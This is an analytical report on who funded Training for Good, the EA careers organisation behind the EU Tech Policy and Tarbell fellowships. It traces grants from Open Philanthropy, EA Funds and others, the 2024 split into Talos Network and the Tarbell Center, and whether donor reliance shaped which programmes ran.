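# Who funded Training for Good: Open Philanthropy's fellowship grants, the other donors, and what reliance on them changed

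## What Training for Good was, and the grants that started it

Training for Good (TFG) was a small careers organisation, founded in 2021, that trained people for jobs in which its founders thought they could do an unusual amount of good. It created the EU Tech Policy Fellowship, which helps graduates move into European policy work on artificial intelligence (AI), and the Tarbell Fellowship, which trains journalists to report on AI. Both have continued since TFG split in 2024 into Talos Network, which took over the policy fellowship, and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism.

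TFG came out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and act on the best ways to do good with money and careers. TFG's largest known funders came from the same movement. Whether they also decided, in effect, which programmes TFG ran depends partly on the terms of their grants, since a donor who pays for one named fellowship influences an organisation differently from a donor who pays its rent.

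### Founders and incubator

Cillian Crosson, Jan-Willem van Putten and Steve Thompson met in the 2021 incubation programme of Charity Entrepreneurship, an organisation that trains would-be founders for two months and gives selected teams money to start a charity. Charity Entrepreneurship reported over 2,000 applications that year. The programme was completed by 27 people and produced five new charities. Three worked on farmed shrimp, laying hens and alcohol taxation respectively, while TFG and High Impact Professionals served the EA movement itself.

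Van Putten had been a management consultant and the director of EA Netherlands. Crosson had taught in a primary school and served as training officer for a student mental health charity in Dublin. Thompson, who joined half-time, had spent more than ten years in corporate training. In their launch announcement, the founders argued that EA had more money than people with the skills to spend it well, while many of the movement's 6,000 or so committed members could not find a useful role. They planned four pilot courses for the first year, and neither fellowship was among them: salary negotiation for people who earn in order to donate, careers in the civil service, an introduction to EA for experienced executives, and grantmaking. They put the chance of dropping at least one pilot at about 65% and gave themselves until September 2022 to find first signs of impact. If they found none, they would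 consider changing course or closing.

By the autumn of 2022, Training for Good had tried about seven programmes and discontinued six. It told supporters that it would keep the EU fellowship, add the Tarbell Fellowship, and develop a third programme that it did not name.

### What the two fellowships offered

TFG first invited applications for the EU fellowship in the spring of 2022, and only EU citizens could apply. It described a programme of about five months, with six weeks of part-time study of AI governance and technology policy, a week of workshops in Brussels, and then a choice of tracks. Fellows on the placement track worked for about three months at a host organisation such as The Future Society or the Centre for European Policy Studies, both think tanks. Fellows on the application track got a month of help looking for jobs at the European Commission, in party politics or in related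 policy work. TFG paid for the Brussels week and offered stipends that it expected to be mostly between €1,250 and €1,750 a month, for up to four months on the placement track and one month on the application track.

The next edition was longer and more generous. According to Training for Good's *Apply now for the EU Tech Policy Fellowship 2023*, it ran for up to eight months, with two weeks in Brussels, placements of about five months and stipends of €1,750 to €2,250 a month. The design has changed little since. In late 2025 the *Talos Fellowship*, as the programme is now called, still combined online study, a week in Brussels and the chance of a paid placement of four to six months.

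When Training for Good (TFG) first advertised the Tarbell Fellowship, in September 2022, it wanted early-career journalists who would cover neglected topics such as global poverty and existential risks (threats to humanity's survival). It offered fellows up to $50,000 for the year from March 2023, a professional journalist as a mentor, and a two-week summit in Oxford. More than 950 people applied for at most ten places. For the 2024 edition, TFG narrowed the subject to AI and promised a placement on the technology desk of a major news outlet. The successor organisation has kept the placements and raised the pay. *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* (Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, 2025) advertised stipends of $60,000 to $80,000, and up to $110,000 for senior fellows.

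At the 2023 rates, a policy fellow on the longest placement cost TFG at most about €13,500 in stipend, while a journalism fellow could cost almost four times as much.

### What a grant leaves the recipient free to do

A seed grant funds a new organisation before it has results. TFG's $175,000 seed grant came with a plan for the year, but the founders could say openly that they would probably abandon part of it, and they did.

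A programme grant pays for a named activity. In 2022, for example, TFG received $68,750 for an "EU Tech Policy Fellowship with ~10 trainees". TFG could adjust the curriculum or the dates, but it could hardly have spent the money on salary negotiation courses.

General operating support may go to any of the recipient's costs, including salaries and the testing of new ideas. TFG later received some from Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker now named Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy recommends grants that are paid largely by Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. In practice, funders sometimes combine general support with funding for a specific program. Open Philanthropy's *Training for Good Operating Costs and EU Tech Policy Fellowship* describes $461,069 for two cohorts of the policy fellowship and general operating support, but doesn't give the amount for each.

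A restriction on a grant may also limit the recipient less than it appears to. Caleb Parikh, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), made this point about a different grantee in *April 2023*, a payout report by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023). He argued that an organisation with flexible money has a reason to offer funders its most attractive project, and can then spend the money this frees on something less attractive. The argument applies only partly to TFG. It may still have had seed money to redirect in early 2022, but a grant for a fellowship it could not otherwise afford would have freed no money for other work.

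### The early grants

Two of TFG's early funders belonged to EA Funds, a group of donor-supported funds. The EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) pays for projects that build the EA community, and the LTFF pays for work on risks to humanity's long-term future. The seed grant and the two funds' known grants to TFG total $951,495.

| Decided | Funder | Amount | Stated purpose | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
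| 2021 | Charity Entrepreneurship | $175,000 | Starting the organisation | Seed grant |
| March 2022 | LTFF | $68,750 | EU fellowship with about ten trainees | Programme grant |
| October 2022 | EAIF | $593,334 | Twelve-month budget for 4.5 staff and trainee stipends | Close to general operating support |
| 2022 or early 2023 | EAIF | $114,411 | Eight-month EU fellowship, mostly placement stipends | Programme grant |

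The LTFF made its grant to van Putten by name. Copies of the EA Funds grants database list it under the third quarter of 2022, but Bergal and colleagues date the decision to March. March must be closer, because TFG had already thanked the fund in its call for applicants, which closed on 19 April.

EAIF's grant of $114,411 is the best explained of the four. In the payout report *June 2023* (Barnes and Zhang, 2023), fund manager Michelle Hutchinson wrote that most of it would pay eight graduates to work at EU think tanks, and that it would also cover a retreat for all the fellows. She thought the model was sensible because think tanks and graduates both had little money. TFG could also point to an earlier cohort, in which three of the five fellows already had permanent jobs in EU policy. The fund's managers worried that the programme might draw people to Brussels who could have worked in Washington,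 where the managers thought policy mattered more, but they disagreed about how serious this concern was.

Her count of five does not match TFG's figure of twelve fellows in 2022, six of them on placements that autumn. She may have counted only people on placements, though that would still leave one out. The grant's date is also uncertain, since copies of the database put it in 2022 but Barnes and Zhang include it among highlights of 2023. The later date fits better with the permanent jobs reported in the application, because those fellows had begun their placements only in September 2022.

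The EAIF grant came after the first cohort, so it cannot have paid for the twelve fellows of 2022. Adding it to the LTFF grant and dividing by twelve, which gives about $15,000 each, would therefore overstate their funding. The LTFF's $68,750 alone comes to about $5,700 for each of the twelve. At the stipends TFG advertised, and with the euro close to a dollar that autumn, six or seven placements and four months of application support would have cost at most about $56,000. The LTFF grant could therefore have covered the first cohort's stipends, with some left for the week in Brussels. The EAIF grant comes to no more than $14,300 for each of the eight later placements, including the retreat. Longer placements and higher stipends account for most of the difference.

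The largest early grant, $593,334 from EAIF in October 2022, is the least documented. It appears in copies of the grants database, where its stated purpose is to cover a year's budget, including 4.5 staff and stipends for trainees. Barnes and Zhang do not discuss it because they chose to write up only grants from 2023. EAIF approved 264 applications in 2022 for about $11.3 million, an average of roughly $43,000, so this grant was about fourteen times the average. TFG needed the money by then, since the founders had planned their first year around the seed grant and a deadline of September 2022. The October grant gave TFG enough to operate for about another year.

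If the list is complete, EAIF supplied about 74% of TFG's early money, which is a high funder concentration (the share of an organisation's income from its largest donor).

### Other donors, and the donors behind the donors

Charity Entrepreneurship's *Training for Good*, a profile for prospective donors, lists $1,540,000 raised as of January 2023. That date appears too early, because the surrounding text announces applications for 2024 and an external review due in October 2023. If the figure is as recent as the text, most of it may be the four early grants plus the $575,000 that Open Philanthropy first announced for the Tarbell Fellowship, which together make about $1,526,000. That would leave some $14,000 from private donors. It would also be indirect evidence for the $593,334 grant, without which the sum falls far short of the total. If the January date is right, almost $590,000 came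 from donors whose names are not public.

No grant to TFG is known from one obvious candidate, the FTX Future Fund, which was the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. The closest evidence is a comment on the fund's launch announcement, in which a reader said the fund's website had listed $470,000 for Charity Entrepreneurship as late as August 2022. Even if that listing was accurate, the fund launched only in 2022, after TFG had received its seed grant.

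It is unclear whether Open Philanthropy contributed to Training for Good's early grants. Charity Entrepreneurship gave $537,000 to the five charities of 2021, and thanked EA Funds, Open Philanthropy and its own seed network, a group of professionals who donate, for the money. Training for Good received the largest share, $175,000, or about a third, but credited it to the seed network alone. The two statements can both be true if Charity Entrepreneurship matched particular donors to particular charities. Neither organisation broke the grant down by donor, so none of it can safely be counted as Open Philanthropy's.

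The link to Open Philanthropy is clearer for the EA Funds money. Open Philanthropy provided about 45% of the LTFF's funding in 2022, according to Bergal and colleagues, and that share of TFG's grant is about $31,000. It also gave EAIF money to regrant. Good Ventures' *Centre for Effective Altruism — Infrastructure Fund Regranting* records one such grant of $4,929,000, equal to more than two-fifths of everything EAIF recommended in 2022. Asya Bergal, who chaired the LTFF, and Max Daniel, who chaired EAIF until 2023, both worked at Open Philanthropy, although Hutchinson investigated TFG's application for the $114,411. Classifying TFG's early income by the grantmaker named on each grant therefore understates how much of it originally came from Good Ventures, but the published figures are not enough to calculate by how much.

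By mid-2023 both funds were short of money and trying to become more independent of Open Philanthropy, which offered to give them two dollars for every dollar from other donors, up to a limit. TFG's next large grants came directly from Open Philanthropy.

### The split, and who kept the name

TFG split in 2024. By September its policy programme had become the Talos Fellowship, which Opportunities for Youth's *Apply Now* (2024) describes as "previously known as the EU Tech Policy Fellowship". Talos Network has presented itself as the former Training for Good, which suggests that the old name simply fell out of use.

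The name "Training for Good" was still in use in the United States. Tarbell raised money there through Players Philanthropy Fund, a Maryland charitable trust that acted as its fiscal sponsor, meaning a registered charity that accepts tax-deductible gifts for a project without that status of its own. Tarbell told donors that it operated as "Players Philanthropy Fund DBA Training for Good" (DBA stands for "doing business as"). The journalism programme was therefore collecting donations under TFG's name while the policy programme's new home claimed descent from TFG. A payment to "Training for Good" from 2024 or later could belong to either organisation, and its stated purpose, policy or journalism, is a safer guide to which one than the recipient's name.

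## What Open Philanthropy paid for

Open Philanthropy published two entries in its grants database that name Training for Good (TFG) as the recipient. One covers the Tarbell Fellowship, and the other covers two grants for the EU Tech Policy Fellowship. Both sums also include an unspecified amount of general operating support. Good Ventures lists both awards in its own database, which indicates that it provided the money.

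| Programme | Award date | Amount | Focus area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarbell Fellowship | September 2023 | $999,000, first published as $575,000 | Global catastrophic risks capacity building |
| EU Tech Policy Fellowship | January 2025 | $461,069 in two grants | Potential risks from advanced AI |

### The Tarbell grant

Open Philanthropy originally listed the Tarbell award as $575,000, and that was still the published figure in May 2024. Good Ventures now lists it as $999,000, with a note that the amount changed in February 2025. Neither has explained the extra $424,000. Both listings describe the grant as support for the one-year fellowship, general operations, and a longer stay for a current fellow.

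Even the smaller amount was probably much more than the fellows' stipends. Training for Good said in an August 2023 job advertisement that it would pay the next Tarbell fellows for six months, after which their newsrooms would pay for three to six more. If TFG took ten fellows at the previous year's top rate of $50,000 a year, six months of stipends would cost $250,000. That would leave $325,000 for the Oxford summit, the fellow's extension and TFG's own costs. Salaries for the two advertised jobs would have totalled at most $105,000 a year. The general support in this grant could therefore have been large enough to matter to the whole organisation.

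TFG could spend general support as it liked, and the money probably came with few formal conditions. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, which describes the funder's recent practice, staff commonly ask for an update every six months and require written reports only where the law does. The law can require them for grants to foreign organisations without US tax-exempt status, and TFG was still applying for charitable status in Britain in August 2023. A grantee that wants more money when a grant ends goes through a new investigation, which looks at its progress since the last one, so TFG had to expect the funder to review its results.

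### Matching the grants to TFG's own totals

In the August 2023 advertisement, TFG also said it had raised "~$1 million" from wealthy individuals and foundations since its founding. The four early grants total $951,495, so rounding or a few private gifts could account for the difference.

This total is further evidence that the $1,540,000 in Charity Entrepreneurship's profile of TFG is misdated, since TFG could hardly have raised that much by January 2023 if it reported only about $1 million in August. The profile also mentions newly opened applications for 2024, and Jan-Willem van Putten (2023) announced those for the EU fellowship on 13 September 2023 in *Applications for EU Tech Policy Fellowship 2024 now open*. The $1,540,000 figure was therefore probably current in September or early October, around the time of the Tarbell award.

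That timing makes it more likely that the profile's figure is almost entirely the four early grants plus the original $575,000. This is an inference, because neither organisation has published a breakdown and a different mix of donors could produce a similar sum.

If the inference is right, it also helps explain the two Tarbell amounts. Using $999,000 instead of $575,000 would have brought the total to about $1.95 million, far above what TFG was reporting. The extra $424,000 was therefore probably added later, rather than left out of the original figure by mistake. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* confirms that the funder sometimes put related grants on a single page, so the current figure may combine the 2023 award with a top-up. A top-up made after the 2024 split would presumably have gone to the new journalism organisation.

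The EU grants are missing from the autumn 2023 total too. Including them would have brought it to almost $2 million.

### What the EU grants could buy

The $461,069 in grants was a modest sum for two cohorts of the EU fellowship. In late 2024 Talos Network told donors that $18,000 would pay for one more placement at a think tank. At that price, the grants would cover at most 25 placements, even with nothing spent on staff. Talos also estimated that a week-long summit in Brussels would cost $60,000. Paying for one summit per cohort would reduce the maximum to 18 placements.

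Staff salaries would have further reduced the number of placements the grants could fund. In December 2023, Training for Good (TFG) was looking for an executive director and a manager for the EU fellowship, at combined salaries of at least €125,000 a year. After one year of those salaries and the two summits, the grants would have paid for about eleven placements. TFG expected to support more than 30 fellows in 2024. Some would not have needed a placement, since the programme also had a training-only track, but the grants still seem to have covered only part of the programme's costs for a year.

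The successor organisations' budgets are further evidence of this. David Conrad, who worked for Talos, wrote in *Talos Network needs your support in 2025* that Talos and Tarbell each had a budget of more than $1.5 million in 2024. The EU grants would have covered less than a third of Talos's budget. Placements may also have become more expensive since then, as Talos Network's *Support Talos AI policy placements* gives a price of €20,000 for six months.

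### When Open Philanthropy made the EU grants

Good Ventures dates the EU grants to January 2025. By then TFG had split, and its policy fellowship had been running under the Talos name for months. The date should be reliable, because Good Ventures' *How do we decide what to fund?* says the foundation publishes the date it officially committed the money.

TFG's own account suggests an earlier decision. In its December 2023 advertisement, TFG wrote that it was "primarily funded by Open Philanthropy at present" and that the EU project had runway until about December 2024. It also planned to run the fellowship twice a year from 2024, and grants for two cohorts would fit that plan well. TFG may not have had those grants yet, since the Tarbell award could have made Open Philanthropy its main funder and some of the general support could have gone to EU work. But TFG was promising to double the size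 of the EU programme, and EAIF's twelve-month budget grant was by then more than a year old.

The January 2025 date is plausible. In late 2024 Talos warned that it would run out of money in January, and it was seeking funding for its next two cohorts, so a grant for two cohorts would have arrived just in time. But if the date is right, Open Philanthropy was funding TFG after it had stopped running the fellowship, and calling the programme by a name that Talos had dropped.

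TFG may still have been the recipient's legal name, which would explain the recipient but not why Open Philanthropy also used the fellowship's old name. Good Ventures records, however, that Open Philanthropy had supported Talos under its own name in July 2024. By late 2024 Talos was also collecting donations through an account held by Talos Network gUG, a German non-profit company.

A late payment is even less plausible. The published date is for the commitment, so a delay in paying should not have changed it. A year's delay would also have been far from normal, since the median time from formal approval to payment in 2024 was 40 days for non-profits outside the United States. TFG also could not have paid its 2024 bills with money that arrived in 2025.

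The best explanation is that Open Philanthropy decided on the grants in the last months of 2023 and listed them late. TFG's fundraising total that autumn apparently didn't include them, but by December TFG had enough money to run the EU project for a year. TFG's call for the summer 2024 cohort, which closed on 21 April, already described the fellowship as a project of Talos, so a grant to TFG for it would make most sense before then. Grant pages usually appeared within a few months, but Open Philanthropy acknowledged that a backlog or a grantee's request could delay them. The Tarbell amount was changed in February 2025, so someone was revising TFG's records around then.

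Listing a grant late should not change its award date, so this explanation also requires someone to have entered the wrong date or used the date of a later second grant for both. Late 2023 is more likely than January 2025, but not certain.

### Why the two programmes had different focus areas

Open Philanthropy placed the Tarbell grant under global catastrophic risks capacity building, one of its focus areas. This area is meant to enlarge and strengthen the community of people working to reduce the risk of worldwide disasters. It pays for training, careers and organisations, and covers other dangers besides AI.

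Open Philanthropy filed the EU grants under potential risks from advanced AI. Julian Hazell described the concern behind this area in *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP*, a 2024 call for funding proposals. The concern is that AI systems might cause catastrophic harm within about 15 years, for example because people misuse them or because humans lose control of systems that act on their own. A programme that moves graduates into European AI policy clearly fits this area. Open Philanthropy had already treated its own American equivalent similarly, filing the $2,869,940 it gave to the 2022 cohort of the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship under both AI risk and biosecurity.

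The division was not strict, however. A $2,344,072 grant for AI fellowships at an organisation called ERA appears in the same part of the Open Philanthropy grants list as the EU money, but under the label of capacity building. The EU fellowship could probably have had that label too. The label is more informative for Tarbell, because it means Open Philanthropy classed a journalism fellowship as a way to build the community working on catastrophic risks, which is a narrower purpose than improving news coverage of AI.

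TFG may have had to convince a different set of staff in each of the two areas. If so, one team could have turned down a fellowship while the other kept funding TFG. But Good Ventures provided the money for both programmes, so deciding to give less could have affected both at once.

### Open Philanthropy's share of the total

Open Philanthropy's grants come to $1,460,069 with the revised Tarbell figure, or about 61% of the $2,411,564 in identified grants to TFG. Its share is about 52% with the original figure.

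| Funder | Amount | Share with Tarbell grant at $999,000 | Share with Tarbell grant at $575,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $1,460,069 or $1,036,069 | 61% | 52% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $707,745 | 29% | 36% |
| Charity Entrepreneurship | $175,000 | 7% | 9% |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $68,750 | 3% | 3% |

These shares depend on counting the EU grants as TFG's. If Open Philanthropy committed that money in January 2025, it counts as funding for Talos instead, and Open Philanthropy's share of TFG's funding falls to 51% using the revised Tarbell figure, or 38% using the original.

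The calculation also leaves out some money. Counting any private gifts to TFG, or the stipends that newsrooms paid directly to Tarbell fellows, would lower Open Philanthropy's share. Open Philanthropy also gave money to EA Funds, and counting the part that reached TFG through the two funds' grants would raise its share. Open Philanthropy left a small number of its grants unpublished, for reasons such as safety and privacy, but there is no sign that any of those went to TFG.

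A single percentage for TFG's whole existence also doesn't show how abruptly its funding changed. All of TFG's identified grants from September 2023 onward came directly from Open Philanthropy, but none of the earlier ones did.

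## Who funded Talos Network and the Tarbell Center after the split

Open Philanthropy remained the main funder of both organisations that came out of TFG, Talos Network and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. The two started at a similar size, each with a budget of more than $1.5 million in 2024. By late 2026, Tarbell's known grants from Open Philanthropy totalled about ten times Talos's.

### Talos nearly ran out of money

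Open Philanthropy recommended a general support grant of $662,378 to Talos, which Good Ventures dates to July 2024. This seems to be Open Philanthropy's first grant to the organisation under its new name. If Talos was spending $1.5 million a year, or $125,000 a month, the grant would have lasted a little over five months.

In late 2024 Talos Network announced that its funding would run out in January 2025. It planned to spend about $2.9 million in 2025 and had yet to raise most of it. It wrote that it would have to consider pausing its work unless it received significant new funding in the next two months.

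Part of the funding gap came from Talos's plans to grow. Applications had risen from 32 in 2022 to nearly 1,000 for the spring 2025 cohort. Talos wanted to run two more cohorts, with 35 to 40 fellows in total, and start a new stream of placements, for example in EU institutions. It also needed a new chief executive, because Cillian Crosson was leaving to focus on Tarbell.

The fellowship's direct costs were a fairly small part of the budget. Talos had 17 think tank placements. Even if each of two cohorts had that many, placements and summits would have cost about $730,000 at Talos's own prices, a quarter of the budget. Staff and expansion presumably made up most of the rest. Talos could therefore have cut its plans substantially and kept the fellowship, but even a smaller programme needed new money by January.

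Conrad also posted an appeal on Manifund, a website where people can fund charitable projects directly, but it raised nothing. The appeal set a goal for 2030 of having at least five major foundations each give Talos more than $1 million a year.

Open Philanthropy then recommended two more grants for general support, totaling $1,493,840, according to Good Ventures. Good Ventures says only that they followed the July 2024 support, so their exact dates are uncertain. They probably came after the appeal, because together they equal just over half of the 2025 budget, and Talos would hardly have described most of that budget as missing if it already had them. They probably also came before the end of 2025, because the description of the grants still uses the name Open Philanthropy, while Talos was calling the funder Coefficient Giving by its next winter appeal.

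At least one of the two grants Open Philanthropy made under the Talos name may have arrived in early 2025, in time to prevent a pause. This possibility slightly weakens the case for dating the EU fellowship grants to January 2025, because they may not have been the grants that kept Talos running.

Talos continued after its 2024 appeal, when it had 66 graduates. A year later, it calculated the share of alumni who had moved into relevant jobs from a total of 83, but also described an alumni network of more than 100. The larger number would fit the planned intake for 2025, and the smaller one may leave out the most recent fellows.

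### Talos's budget for 2026

Talos Network projected a budget of €2.5 million for 2026. That was about $2.9 million at the time, the same amount it had wanted for 2025. It expected previous donors to give about 80%, or €2 million. It hoped to raise €200,000 of the remaining €500,000 that winter from a wider range of donors, partly because it thought relying on one American funder limited where it could place fellows.

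Talos was in a much safer position than a year earlier, although the €2 million was a forecast and probably depended on Coefficient Giving, which had supplied most of its budget in the past. The result of the appeal is not known. Even if it raised the full €200,000, or 8% of the budget, previous donors would still have provided between 80% and 91% of Talos's income, depending on how much of the other €300,000 it found.

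Talos said that most of its money came from one funder, and the published grants are roughly consistent with that. The grants made under its own name total $2,156,218, or about 49% of the $4.4 million it budgeted for 2024 and 2025 together. Including the EU fellowship grants raises the share to about 59%. Both percentages are rough, because the 2024 budget was "more than" $1.5 million and Talos may not have raised everything it wanted for 2025.

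### Tarbell's donors

Open Philanthropy recommended grants to Tarbell of $816,000 in November 2024 and $2,888,000 in August 2025. The second grant was larger than all the funder's known grants to Talos combined.

Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* gives a fuller list. It is a page in the Trace database, Manifund's compilation of AI safety grant records from public sources, and in November 2026 it showed $25,993,457 from 11 funders. The last column below shows the shares without a grant that Trace seems to have assigned to the wrong organisation.

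| Donor | Grants | Amount | Share on Trace | Share without the EAIF grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 5 | $23,100,930 | 89% | 91% |
| Jaan Tallinn | 3 | $2,110,000 | 8% | 8% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | 1 | $593,334 | 2% | – |
| Future of Life Institute | 1 | $150,000 | 1% | 1% |
| Seven small donors | 7 | $39,193 | under 1% | under 1% |

EAIF gave TFG $593,334 in October 2022. Trace wrongly lists the whole grant under Tarbell. The grant paid for TFG's general budget, so some of it must have gone to the EU fellowship. Trace's figures therefore overstate the journalism programme's early income and omit a large part of the policy programme's.

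Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the only other donor on the list who has given more than $1 million. He gave through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to him and a few other donors. His latest grant, in September 2026, was $807,000 for general support, so his two earlier grants must have totalled $1,303,000. The *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* entry in Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of public-interest technology projects, dates the fund's earlier support to 2024 and 2025. It also dates the money from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, to 2024.

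Tarbell had tried to find other donors. Marcus Abramovitch, who gave $7,500, complained in October 2025 that it was "trying very hard for non-OP dollars", meaning money from outside Open Philanthropy. He thought this was bad for the EA community as a whole. Marius Hobbhahn recommended another of the small gifts, $10,000, as a regrantor, someone who decides where to send other people's money. Trace dates this gift to June 2026, but Hobbhahn announced it in September 2025, so Trace's dates for the small donations are not reliable.

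The database is also incomplete. Civic Tech Field Guide names seven donors who do not appear among Trace's 11:

- the Casey & Family Foundation
- ACX Grants
- the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund
- the Newman Family Charitable Fund
- the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation
- Cullen O'Keefe
- Hazel Browne

The directory lists no amounts for them, but it seems unlikely that they gave enough to bring Coefficient Giving's share below 80%. That would have taken about $3.5 million between them, considerably more than Tallinn gave.

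The Shiller Foundation was also a donor to TFG itself, because it gave in 2023 as well as 2024, and the Tarbell Fellowship was still a TFG programme in 2023. The 2023 gift would have been part of the small and mostly anonymous private income that TFG reported alongside its large grants.

### Coefficient Giving's largest grants

The three grants that can be identified individually total $4,703,000, far less than the $23.1 million on Trace. They are the $999,000 grant for the Tarbell Fellowship in 2023 and the two grants to Tarbell under its own name. If Trace's five Coefficient Giving grants include the 2023 grant, the two unidentified grants must total about $18.4 million. If they don't, three grants are unidentified and must total about $19.4 million. In either case, at least one unidentified grant was larger than $6.4 million, more than twice the size of the August 2025 grant.

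These very large grants are probably recent. Manifund's chart of Tarbell's yearly income has a scale that goes up to $20 million, which suggests that Tarbell received more than $15 million in a single year. That year is more likely to be 2026 than 2025, because Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews non-profits for donors, still rated Tarbell's need for funding as high in November 2025.

The fellowship alone does not explain why Tarbell would need so much money. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, which is critical of the programme, reports that the fellowship grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025. Sixteen fellows at $80,000 each, the top of the standard range Tarbell advertised for 2026, would cost $1.28 million a year.

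The growth has also made Tarbell harder to sustain without its main donor. Tallinn's grant of September 2026 is the largest recent one from any other donor, and it would have covered little more than half of Tarbell's budget in 2024, when the organisation was much smaller. Talos depends on the same funder, but it needs little enough money that one or two new foundations could replace most of it. Tarbell would need several donors as large as Tallinn, or another on the scale of Coefficient Giving.

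### The $10 million for newsrooms

Tarbell announced in October 2026 that it would become a large funder itself. It pledged to spend $10 million by the end of 2027 on coverage of AI by mainstream and independent outlets, according to *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026). *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) describes the amount as a minimum that Tarbell aims to distribute, which makes it more a target than a binding commitment.

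The first two grants went to projects connected with NPR, the American public radio network. NPR's Power and Influence team received $250,000, and *Machine Gods*, a new video show by the technology journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose, received $480,000. Other newsrooms and media ventures can apply until 11 December 2026. Grants can fund reporting teams, investigative units or new outlets, and Tarbell's priorities include the leading AI companies, lobbying, and AI policy in the United States, Britain and the EU.

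Tarbell had previously committed only about $400,000 over four years, in grants of $1,000 to $20,000, according to *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), an AI-assisted summary of Tani's report. The new grants will normally be between $50,000 and $500,000, though some could be worth several million. After the NPR awards, Tarbell still has about $9.3 million to give away in little more than a year, which would take at least 19 grants within the normal range.

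Neither Roush nor Abu-Fadel says who is paying for the programme. Abu-Fadel names Coefficient Giving as one of the organisation's backers but doesn't link it to the $10 million. Coefficient Giving is still the most likely source of most of the money. The other donations to Tarbell listed on Trace, excluding the EAIF grant, total about $2.3 million, and Tarbell has already spent part of that. Tallinn's latest grant could have paid for the two NPR awards, but it equals only 8% of the pledge. Coefficient Giving's largest grants could cover all $10 million and leave more than $8 million for the fellowship and other work.

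Tarbell could also have a new donor. It names donors who give more than $10,000, so a large gift should eventually appear on its list. It may also have announced the target before raising all the money.

If Coefficient Giving is the source, newsrooms that take the grants will be receiving its money indirectly, as TFG did through EA Funds.

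## Did reliance on these funders decide which programmes ran?

TFG depended on a few donors, but it could still have chosen its own programmes. The claim that donors chose them has at least three versions, and each needs different evidence.

The strongest version of the claim is that a donor told TFG to start, change or stop a programme, and TFG obeyed against its own judgement. If so, that should have left some trace, such as a condition in a grant or a change of plan soon after a donor's decision.

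Funders could have influenced TFG's programmes without giving instructions if TFG knew what its likely donors wanted and picked programmes to suit them. This assumes that TFG had few other places to ask for money, and that it would have chosen differently with more options. The first assumption is well supported. *Improving impact infrastructure in the talent space*, which considers the case for an independent evaluator of careers organisations, cites a 2024 report that Open Philanthropy and EA Funds supplied 80% of the funding in this field. The second assumption is hard to test because it concerns what TFG would have done with different donors.

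Selection would mean that TFG proposed programmes it already wanted to run and donors paid for some of them. Donors would then have affected which programmes survived without changing what TFG wanted.

### How TFG chose its first programmes

In 2021 TFG called itself cause-neutral, meaning it was willing to train people to work on any sufficiently important problem. The founders listed more than 40 possible programmes and scored them on seven criteria.

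| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Likelihood that training would work | 27% |
| Ease of measuring results | 17% |
| Fit with the founders' experience | 15% |
| Speed of feedback | 14% |
| Strength of the reasoning from training to impact | 12% |
| Ease of finding participants | 12% |
| Neglect by other organisations | 8% |

The weights add up to 105%, which is more than rounding can explain. The mistake would not have changed the ranking if TFG applied the same weights to every idea. The founders then estimated the impact of the ten highest-ranked ideas and picked four pilots. The EU fellowship was not one of them, although a course on civil service careers was. TFG was also already surveying people in Europe who worked in policy or wanted to.

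The criteria did not include whether a donor would pay. This is only weak evidence that the founders did not choose programmes by anticipating what donors would fund. They already had their seed grant and believed that EA had more money than it could use, so they had little reason to score ideas on funding. They cited an estimate that donors had committed about $46 billion to long-term causes and to building the movement.

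Charity Entrepreneurship, whose donor network provided the seed grant, also influenced the founders by suggesting programmes and supplying some of the research behind the choice. One of the four pilots, the grantmaking course, was meant to relieve a staff shortage at EA funders.

### The programme that survived

The EU fellowship was the only first-year programme that TFG kept, and the only one known to have had its own grant, which came from the LTFF.

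In *Announcing the EU Tech Policy Fellowship*, TFG argued that many good candidates in EA never applied for technology policy jobs because they lacked contacts, confidence or experience of applying. It referred people interested in American policy to Open Philanthropy's own fellowship, so it knew that a major funder already liked this kind of programme. That fits the idea that TFG chose programmes it expected funders to like. But copying a promising American model for Europe would also have made sense if TFG had not been trying to please Open Philanthropy.

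When TFG dropped the other six programmes in November 2022, it said it had spread itself too thinly. The EU fellowship had placed seven people at think tanks, and TFG expected to learn within about six months whether similar fellowships worked. It also thought its team was good at arranging partnerships. These reasons closely match three of the 2021 criteria: measurable results, fast feedback and fit with the team.

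TFG's comments on the discontinued programmes were mostly about their value:

- **Salary negotiation.** The 35 participants became more confident, but TFG worried that the course might keep some of them in jobs that left them little to donate, when they were well suited to working directly on important problems. It might also discourage others from moving to jobs that would let them donate more.
- **Policy careers workshops.** Several participants changed jobs. Former trainees and interns took the programme over, so it continued without TFG.
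- **Grantmaking.** TFG judged the pilot with about ten people largely unsuccessful, mainly because most of them had no money to give away.
- **Other programmes.** TFG also stopped coaching EA leaders, training would-be entrepreneurs and running a contest in which teams criticised EA ideas. It said only that these no longer fitted its scope.

The grantmaking course is the only case where TFG mentioned another funder's activity. The FTX Future Fund had begun giving individuals money to regrant, and TFG thought this did more to diversify funding than its course could. That reason concerned whether the course was needed, not who would pay for it. FTX collapsed the same month, but TFG did not revive the course, so the failed pilot was probably reason enough to end it.

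TFG discontinued programmes that coached EA leaders and tested EA ideas, both of which a community-building fund like EAIF would have had good reason to support. This is evidence that TFG was not simply trying to please EAIF, its largest donor at the time.

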